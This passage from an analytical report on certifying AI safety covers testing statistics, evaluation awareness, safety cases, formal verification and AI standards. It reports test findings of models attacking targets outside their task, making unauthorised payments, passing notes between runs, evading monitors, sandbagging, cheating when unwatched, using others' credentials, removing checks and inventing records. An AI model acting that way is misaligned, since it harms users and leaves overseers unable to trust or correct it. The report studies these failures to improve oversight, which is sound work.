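So the correct factor is smaller than Russell's but still enormous, provided the estimates of the risk are roughly right. Those estimates are opinions, while the nuclear figures at least start from data about pumps and valves. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel, told Mint she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". But Russell's case doesn't depend on the engineers' pessimism, because a risk of one in a million a year would still be a hundred times his limit, and nobody can currently show that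 the risk is even that low.

With about eight billion people alive, a limit of one in 100 million amounts to 80 expected deaths a year worldwide, fewer than die on American roads in a day. By that measure the limit is strict but reasonable. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will want a stricter one.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If no failures occur, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure show that a system fails less than about 1 per cent of the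 time. Showing a rate below one in ten million a year takes about 30 million system-years without a failure, or about 47 million with one failure.

| Limit | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| US benchmark for core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| British objective for accidents killing 100 or more: 1 in 10 million a year | 30 million site-years |
| Russell's limit for losing control of AI: 1 in 100 million a year | 300 million years |
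| Catastrophic aircraft failure: 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Even 10,000 test rigs running day and night would need 34 years to accumulate three billion hours. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

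Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A tester who starts with no strong opinion about a program and watches it run for a year without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another year without failing. To be confident of much longer failure-free operation, the tester needs good reasons, from the beginning, to think the program extremely reliable.

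Aviation regulators prescribe how carefully engineers must write, review and test flight software, and demand more care where a fault could be fatal. They do not ask manufacturers to measure the software's failure rate. The comparison between AI and aircraft is weaker as a result, because confidence in flight software comes partly from people being able to read the code and trace each part to a requirement, which nobody can do with the parameters of a language model.

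A regulator who required tests to show that a system meets Russell's limit would therefore be banning every system the limit covers, however safe. Some supporters of the limit would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban. For more common and less serious harms, such as a wrong payment, a regulator could set a limit that a company can test.

### A million copies are not a million trials

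A company might hope to collect 30 million system-years quickly by running many copies of its model, since 100 million copies would run for that long in total in less than four months.

But all the copies have the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. Suppose a model will misbehave as soon as banks introduce a new kind of login page. A million copies that run for a year before the change never encounter the page, and they can all fail in the week it appears. Their year without failures is little evidence of how the model will behave after the change, however many copies ran.

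Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. They divide the number of interviews, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how closely the answers within a household agree. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that one copy fails given that another has failed. If that chance is 1 per cent, a million copies provide about as much evidence as a hundred independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide here, but it shows that even slight dependence between copies can greatly reduce the evidence they provide.

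Even separately written programs tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli examined a popular plan for making software safer, in which several teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. The plan's promised reliability is calculated by multiplying the programs' failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently. But in an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

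AI agents can also influence one another during a test. *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report published by Mediafax in September 2026, reports that models in training at OpenAI passed notes between separate runs through an internal file store and used them to improve their answers. OpenAI acknowledged that this can undermine the assumption that its training and test samples are independent.

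Risk also grows with the number of copies. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance that at least one did so would be almost one in ten. Keeping the total within Russell's limit would require a yearly risk of no more than about one in 100 trillion per copy.

Large samples measure common failures well. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulated workspace. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 cases of behaviour that a user would probably object to strongly, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence that Astra behaves better at this kind of work. The monitor flagged no cases in its most severe category, behaviour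 that is part of a broader plan against the company's wishes. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such cases is below about one in 18,000 tasks, assuming that the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing. A company that ran a million tasks a day could still have about 55 such cases daily without contradicting the test.

### A different prompt, a different failure rate

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Engineers can test brakes across the relevant speeds, loads and temperatures, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions and the tools it has, and customers can combine these in ways no tester has tried.

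The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Because a small change in the instructions made this much difference, a customer cannot use either rate to predict how Astra would behave with another wording.

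Safeguards can also work differently on different models. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately tricky office tasks, with and without written instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation. The instructions cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for Sol, but only from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. A wholesaler that changed the model behind its purchasing agent could not assume that earlier test results still applied.

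### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model may recognize signs of a test in its input and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

The rates have risen quickly. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort the rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The commentator thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI then reported more signs of awareness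 in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had also gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings and access restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

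Models' success depended on whether they identified the purpose of the test. When they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment, in which telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose sharply raised or lowered its success rate. Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models, and could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

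An experiment on a different company's model suggests the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice describes it as tentative. Together with Hsu and Arnesen's results, however, it suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can distort the results in either direction, so a certifier cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

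Such tests can still rank models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A ranking is enough for a company choosing between two versions, but a legal limit needs an absolute rate.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also weakens the 3/n rule. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises half of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 5,000 tests count, so the upper bound on its failure rate doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. The loss is probably more serious than this doubling, because the recognised tests are probably not a random half. A test with an unguarded password looks more artificial than one with routine programming, so the tests for the most serious misconduct are likely to count for least.

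A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepted in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and that Astra could deliberately underperform when asked to, without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it does show that reading a model's written reasoning, the main way to measure its awareness of tests, is becoming less reliable.

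Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. The UK institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from companies other than OpenAI had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A company therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation by saying the model knew nobody would get hurt.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's conventional tests with a probability of 99.72 per cent, and that replaying realistic usage lowered the rate sharply. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which several models had produced. When OpenAI asked another model to tell the real sessions from the replays, it mistook Astra's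 replay for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time; if the imitation were perfect, the figure would be 50 per cent. The simulation is good, but OpenAI expects later models to notice more of its flaws.

### Safety cases

Littlewood and Strigini's result implies that strong confidence needs evidence from outside the test record. A safety case can organise such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator states one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A reader can see which claims fail if a piece of evidence is wrong.

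*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments an AI developer could make for the safety of its system. The developer could argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that monitors and access limits would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even if it had the opportunity to do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The argument from weakness is the easiest to test, but it is becoming harder to make. OpenAI classifies Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so OpenAI can no longer claim that its models are too poor at hacking to do harm.

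The purchasing agent shows how the parts combine. Suppose the wholesaler claims that unauthorised payments will cost less than €100,000 a year. Tests indicate that one in every 1,000 payments the agent attempts is unauthorised and that a monitor misses one in 100 of these. The bank rejects any payment above €20,000. At 50,000 payments a year, the expected number of unauthorised payments that get through is 50,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 0.5. The expected loss is therefore at most €10,000 a year, well below the claimed limit. The bank's cap on each payment applies whatever the agent tries to do.

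The monitor is the weak part of this case. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment by accident will not hide it, but one that does so deliberately may also disguise it. The monitor could then miss far more than one in 100 deliberate attempts, and the multiplication would be wrong, as it was for the pumps. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when told to try. The wholesaler can tolerate this because the bank still caps each loss, but a developer making a claim about a catastrophe has no equivalent cap.

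Safety cases have failed in practice. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger. Many of the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages such mistakes, since people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

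Defenders reply that a good safety case must also record the best reasons for doubting each claim, and answer them. OpenAI is trying something similar by giving AI agents a lot of computing power to look for ways to make its models misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI wants such audits to become a core part of its safety cases. They answer Leveson better than another set of fixed tests would, because an auditor succeeds by finding a fault. But if an auditor finds nothing, nobody can turn that result into a probability without knowing how many faults the auditor usually misses. The value of a safety case also depends on who reviews it.

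### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and colleagues go further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proposing that developers of the most critical systems supply a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the same mathematical language. A verifier then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification, provided the world model is accurate. Others can check the proof, which may put an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification instead of proving that it never will.

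Suppose an AI system schedules a large battery on an electricity grid. According to the world model, the battery starts the day at no more than 25°C and warms by at most 4°C for each hour at full power. The specification requires it to stay below 50°C. The AI proposes six consecutive hours at full power, and the verifier approves the schedule because the battery would reach at most 25 + (6 × 4) = 49°C. It would reject seven hours because the battery could reach 53°C.

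The verifier examines only the schedule, so nobody has to understand the AI that produced it. It would reject a malicious schedule for the same reason as a careless one. The proof also covers every starting temperature up to 25°C and every rate of warming up to 4°C an hour. Because the proof does not rely on samples, the 3/n rule does not apply, and the AI gains nothing by recognising a test.

Engineers have proved properties of real software this way. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, showing that about 8,700 lines of code did what their specification required. It took roughly 20 person-years. Neural networks are harder. Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft in 2017, but each of its networks had only 300 artificial neurons. Dalrymple and his co-authors can avoid this problem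 where the AI produces something simple enough to check, such as a battery schedule or a short program. (A computer could also demand such a proof before running a program, an idea called proof-carrying code.)

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. If a damaged cell warms by 6°C an hour, faster than the proof assumes, the battery reaches 61°C even though the proof is valid. Nobody has a model of biology or human society accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless or that a message will not mislead its reader. The chance that the model is wrong can also raise the overall risk far above the proven figure. Suppose a proof puts the risk of an accident at one in a billion, but the model has a one-in-a-hundred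 chance of omitting something important, which would raise the risk to one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand.

Dalrymple and his co-authors anticipated part of this criticism. A world model can be cautious, for example by allowing for 7°C of warming an hour when engineers expect 4°C. It can also include several competing theories, with the proof required to hold under all of them. Sensors can check the model during use and hand control to a simple backup if the battery warms faster than it should. This reply is convincing for batteries, and engineers already rely on similar assumptions when they build bridges. Modelling a battery also has an advantage over testing an agent directly, because batteries do not behave differently during a test. The reply is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because its surroundings include everyone who talks to it.

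The British government's research agency ARIA backed the approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The large developers have so far relied on other evidence. OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment describes fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and adversarial audits, but no proofs about its models' effects on the world.

One part of the programme, writing proofs, has become easier since 2024. Proofs like the one for seL4 took years of expert labour, but AI systems can now do much of this work. Late in 2026 thezvi mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, obtained with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Even if the proof holds up, it removes only one of the obstacles. A computer can check it because mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis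 states, but nobody has written an equally exact statement of what it means to treat a supplier honestly.

For the purchasing agent, the most useful proofs would concern the software around it. Engineers could prove that the payment program never releases more than €20,000 without a manager's digital signature. They could not prove that the agent will ignore a supplier's password it finds in an old email, but they could prove that the company's network blocks every login outside an approved list, which would make the password useless to the agent.

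## What do existing technical standards require, and do any rule out a design?

A developer can offer a regulator test results, a safety case or even a proof. In most industries, technical standards specify which evidence counts and how much is enough. Committees have published dozens of standards for AI. Most set out how a company should manage its work, and none forbids the long-term planning agents that Cohen and his co-authors want to ban. The few that restrict how engineers build a system come mainly from industrial safety and aviation.

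### How a committee writes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, and each country has one vote. A project starts when enough countries vote for a proposal and name experts to work on it. The experts write a draft, the committee comments, and the countries vote in a twelve-week enquiry. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, the countries vote again on the final text.

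The experts come from companies, consultancies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups, and their employers usually pay for their time. Even Luxembourg has 28 delegates on its national AI commission, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the country's standards authority. SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in development in July 2026, according to the same data sheet.

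ISO allows 18 to 36 months for a standards project. European standards take about six years on average, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a law in October 2026 to cut this to four. A six-year project finishing in 2026 would have begun two years before the release of ChatGPT.

### Certifying a company

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess their risks against those criteria, decide how to treat them, and consider how their systems affect people. It also requires internal audits, reviews by senior managers and correction of failures. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting how the organisation verifies a system, but an organisation may leave out any control if it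 justifies doing so. No clause sets a maximum error rate or forbids an architecture.

The wholesaler with the purchasing agent could therefore earn a certificate without making the agent safe. Suppose it decides to tolerate €100,000 a year in unauthorised payments, though it could also have chosen €1 million, then puts a manager in charge and audits the arrangement every six months. An auditor can confirm all of this, and the agent can still log in with a supplier's password. The company must then investigate and correct the problem, which is useful but comes after the intrusion.

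Saparning (2026) makes the same objection in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, arguing that an ISO certificate shows that a company followed the right procedures, but not whether a particular system should run in a particular place. His paper promotes his own rival certificate and offers no case of a certified company causing harm, but the clauses support him. Anthropic's experience shows the gap in practice. It obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, yet Stelling and colleagues gave it a low score for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The certificate and the score cover different documents, so they do not contradict each other.

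ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is even weaker than ISO/IEC 42001. It adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI, with clauses on principles, the organisation's framework and the steps of the process. It is written as advice, with "should" where ISO/IEC 42001 has "shall", so it contains no requirements that a company could breach or an auditor could certify against.

Management standards are still useful. The Nimrod's safety case failed largely because people treated it as paperwork, and better tests will not make a company safe if nobody there has to act on a bad result. A rule that somebody must review incidents also remains useful when the model changes.

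The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar approach. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, but as Saparning points out, it sets no thresholds. NIST's more recent work is closer to engineering. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as testing and documentation, to save standards committees time. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and identity. Identity matters for the purchasing agent because it sends email from the department's account. If it had its own credentials, the company could cancel them without locking out the staff, and suppliers would know when they were dealing with software.

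### Standards that restrict a design

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when it overheats. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). A system that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. The software part, IEC 61508-3, rates programming techniques for each level. Its 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the techniques for software architecture. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

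This entry covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system, such as a controller that works out for itself how to carry on after losing a sensor, though engineers sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in safety systems. Even at SIL 4, an engineer may use the technique by giving reasons that the safety assessor accepts. Software that rearranges itself while running has the same ratings. The committee probably disliked both techniques because nobody can fully examine in advance what the system will do. That objection applies more strongly to a modern language model.

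ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) deals directly with modern AI, which it sorts into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards do not fully cover Class II, but engineers can fill the gaps with other methods. They know of no adequate methods for Class III. The report identifies no adequate way to use Class III technology in a component that itself makes automatic safety decisions, but it is much more permissive when other equipment separates the component from the safety function.

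A large language model would probably belong in Class III if it had to decide when to shut down the chemical plant. The same model could suggest more efficient production schedules, as long as a conventional controller shut the plant down at a fixed temperature regardless of the model's suggestions. The bank's €20,000 limit on the purchasing agent's payments follows the same principle.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. SC 42 is preparing a set of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it, but Portail Qualité still listed them as unfinished in July 2026.

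The safety organisation that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, in 2020. The standard lets manufacturers choose the design, but they must write a safety case, have it assessed independently, and measure whether its claims remain true on the road. If the safety case assumes that the car detects pedestrians at 50 metres, the manufacturer should count how often it detects them later than that. Each late detection is evidence against the safety case, even if nobody is hurt. This kind of monitoring suits AI agents better than a single test before release, because it does not require the manufacturer to foresee every situation. But UL 4600 sets no limit on a vehicle's overall accident rate.

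Aviation has come closest to excluding a design. EASA's guidance on machine learning, issued in 2024, covers models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed afterwards. It doesn't cover a model that keeps learning in flight, since the aircraft in service would no longer match the one the authority examined. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise separates "learned" AI from AI that is still learning. EASA's guidance also covers only systems that assist or work alongside people, so it gives more autonomous ones no route to approval. EASA began consulting on its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025.

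A rule against learning after deployment would still allow most of today's AI agents. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release but, as Osogami points out, an agent can keep notes and read them on its next run. The purchasing agent could record in March that a supplier's password works and use it again in April, without any change to its parameters. A rule for agents would have to cover their stored notes as well as the model.

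The engineers' association IEEE has published a voluntary standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, IEEE 7009 (2024), and another that defines measurable levels of transparency, IEEE 7001 (2021). Like Russell's termination obligation, IEEE 7009 addresses how a system can stop without causing harm.

All these restrictions depend on the component's role. Safety engineers accept an unpredictable component if something predictable stands between it and the danger. This is easy to arrange when the danger is an unsafe temperature or a wrong payment, but there is no single place to put such a barrier for an agent that can write programs and send email.

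### The European route

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, people must be able to oversee the system, and it must be suitably accurate. Standards supply the detail, as they have for other European product laws since 1985. The European Commission explained how this works in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

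Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request, in this case to cover particular articles of the AI Act. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised the request in 2025. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, but they do not vote or write the text. Once the national standards bodies have approved a standard, the Commission compares it with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard have a presumption of conformity with the articles it covers. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

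Russell wants providers to carry the burden of proof, but the presumption shifts it to the authority when a provider has followed a cited standard. The provider has then demonstrated enough on the points the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. This serves Russell's aim only if meeting the standard is good evidence of safety.

The first AI standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. National bodies received the draft in October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026. When it was published, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said, "This standard changes everything." It took effect on 14 October, after the citation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon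 Scanner* (2026) says the presumption covers only Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and secure.

| Standard (pr = draft) | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited; in effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to national bodies for enquiry in May 2026 |
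| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

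The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, although accepting it could have saved time. It did so because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally on what risk means and what the management system is for. In ISO's management standards, risk includes anything uncertain that affects an organisation's objectives, whereas in the Act it means the probability and severity of harm. If a recruitment tool is biased, ISO's definition covers a lawsuit against the company that sells it, while the Act's covers harm to the applicants it wrongly rejects.

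The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It also favours requirements on a product's design and properties, and discourages requirements on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is an odd standard to start with by that measure because it covers a company's management system, though Article 17 of the AI Act requires one. The draft standards on logging and human oversight matter more for design. Article 14 already requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Russell's termination obligation is similar, but also requires shutting down every copy.

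CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", which leaves companies much to decide for themselves. One maker of recruitment software might tolerate wrongly rejecting 1 in 100 qualified applicants, while another tolerates 1 in 20. Both could follow the procedure if they had evidence for their criteria and took account of accepted good practice. Article 9 of the AI Act does, however, require providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

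These standards might not apply to the purchasing agent. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not buying supplies. The Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, but the loss of control that worries Russell could begin with a general-purpose model that nobody has put to a high-risk use.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

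The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, each standard's structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. Some of these problems were predictable, since the committee had to write requirements that would suit both a border-control system and an exam-marking program. It also had to turn legal ideas such as fundamental rights into something engineers could check.

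CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up standards development. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passed the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. These warnings did not fully come true, at least for EN 18286, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed in June 2026.

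The EU then changed the law to delay the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes a heavier burden on companies than expected to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The Council of the EU (2026) made its decision on 29 June, less than five weeks before most of the duties were due to apply. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. These dates are sixteen and twelve months later than planned, respectively.

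Companies had a fair case for a delay. A provider may legally comply without a harmonised standard, but it would have had to guess what accuracy or oversight an authority would accept, and a wrong guess could have been expensive. The delay leaves the people whom the duties protect without that protection for longer, possibly beyond 2027. A system already in service when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although different rules apply to public authorities. A company whose recruitment tool would struggle to comply therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027, before the duties begin, and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

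The episode also creates a bad incentive, because a company that dislikes a law gains from slow committee work if late standards can delay that law. Nothing in the record shows that anyone in JTC 21 deliberately caused delay, and the new law sets calendar dates that would not automatically move if the standards missed another deadline.

### Does industry write weak rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complains that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. It counted 143 members and classed 55 per cent as representing companies or consultancies, 16 per cent as academics and 9 per cent as civil society. These figures come second-hand from wizcazea.pages.dev's *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a questionnaire among the committee's experts, in which civil society, public authorities, academics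 and independents together made up more than half.

The two counts may classify people differently, since a freelance consultant could call herself independent while working for a technology company. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission told the group that it held no documents listing the experts' affiliations. It defended keeping drafts secret by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. That argument limits the effect of a March 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). In November, the European Ombudsman sided at least partly with the critics (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

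An association of small businesses chairs the committee's working group on risk and quality management, trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC welcomed EN 18286, and says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed from the beginning. But ANEC's EU operating grant averages €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, from toys to AI, while a large technology company can pay for several specialists on AI alone. The Commission accepts that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for groups like ANEC to take part.

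Even a clear industry majority would not prove that the rules are weak. The draft on risk management sets no risk limit, but this is not necessarily a concession to companies. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, has almost the same sentence, and the AI committee borrowed some of its definitions. However, manufacturers of dangerous medical devices must also provide clinical evidence and undergo outside review. Letting companies set their own risk limits could be more harmful in AI, where many providers will assess themselves and there is no comparable body of evidence.

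Industrial engineers also helped write IEC 61508, and they marked AI fault correction as not recommended. They knew what happens when a chemical plant explodes, and their own companies would have to pay for the damage. AI companies have had less experience of accidents and would suffer little from a harm spread across society. Their influence on standards is therefore most worrying where the damage falls on other people, as when a recruitment tool rejects applicants who never learn why.

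### Do early standards freeze poor methods?

The entry in IEC 61508-3 supports this criticism. The 2010 edition kept a description of AI that fits the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which followed rules that people had written. The entry therefore gives little help to an engineer who wants to use a neural network today.

Test methods for language models become outdated much faster, because newer models more often detect that they are being tested. If a committee had prescribed a fixed set of tests in 2024, companies might now be earning a presumption of conformity by passing tests that their models recognised. The draft on risk management could encourage this, because it defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". It notes that this need not include experimental research, and the best work on test awareness is still experimental.

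The proposal to skip votes had a related weakness. If experts pointed out a faulty method during the enquiry, the committee could still publish the standard and leave the correction to the next edition. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but would be under pressure to accept it as the 2027 deadline approached.

ISO/IEC 42001 largely avoids becoming outdated because it names no specific test. For the same reason, it cannot be used to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. A standard that restricts designs will become outdated faster, so the committee responsible for it needs a way to revise it quickly. The committee could put the lasting requirement in the standard, such as a stop function that halts an agent and every program it has started, and put the test for it in a separate technical specification. ISO can approve a specification with less agreement than a full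 standard needs, and the committee could replace it when models learn to recognise the test.

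## Who would certify an AI system, and how far could the certificate be trusted?

Somebody has to check whether a company has met a standard. This can be a government agency before a system goes on sale, a private body licensed by the government, or an auditor who examines the developer at regular intervals. The choice determines what happens when the checker is not satisfied.

### Approval by a government agency

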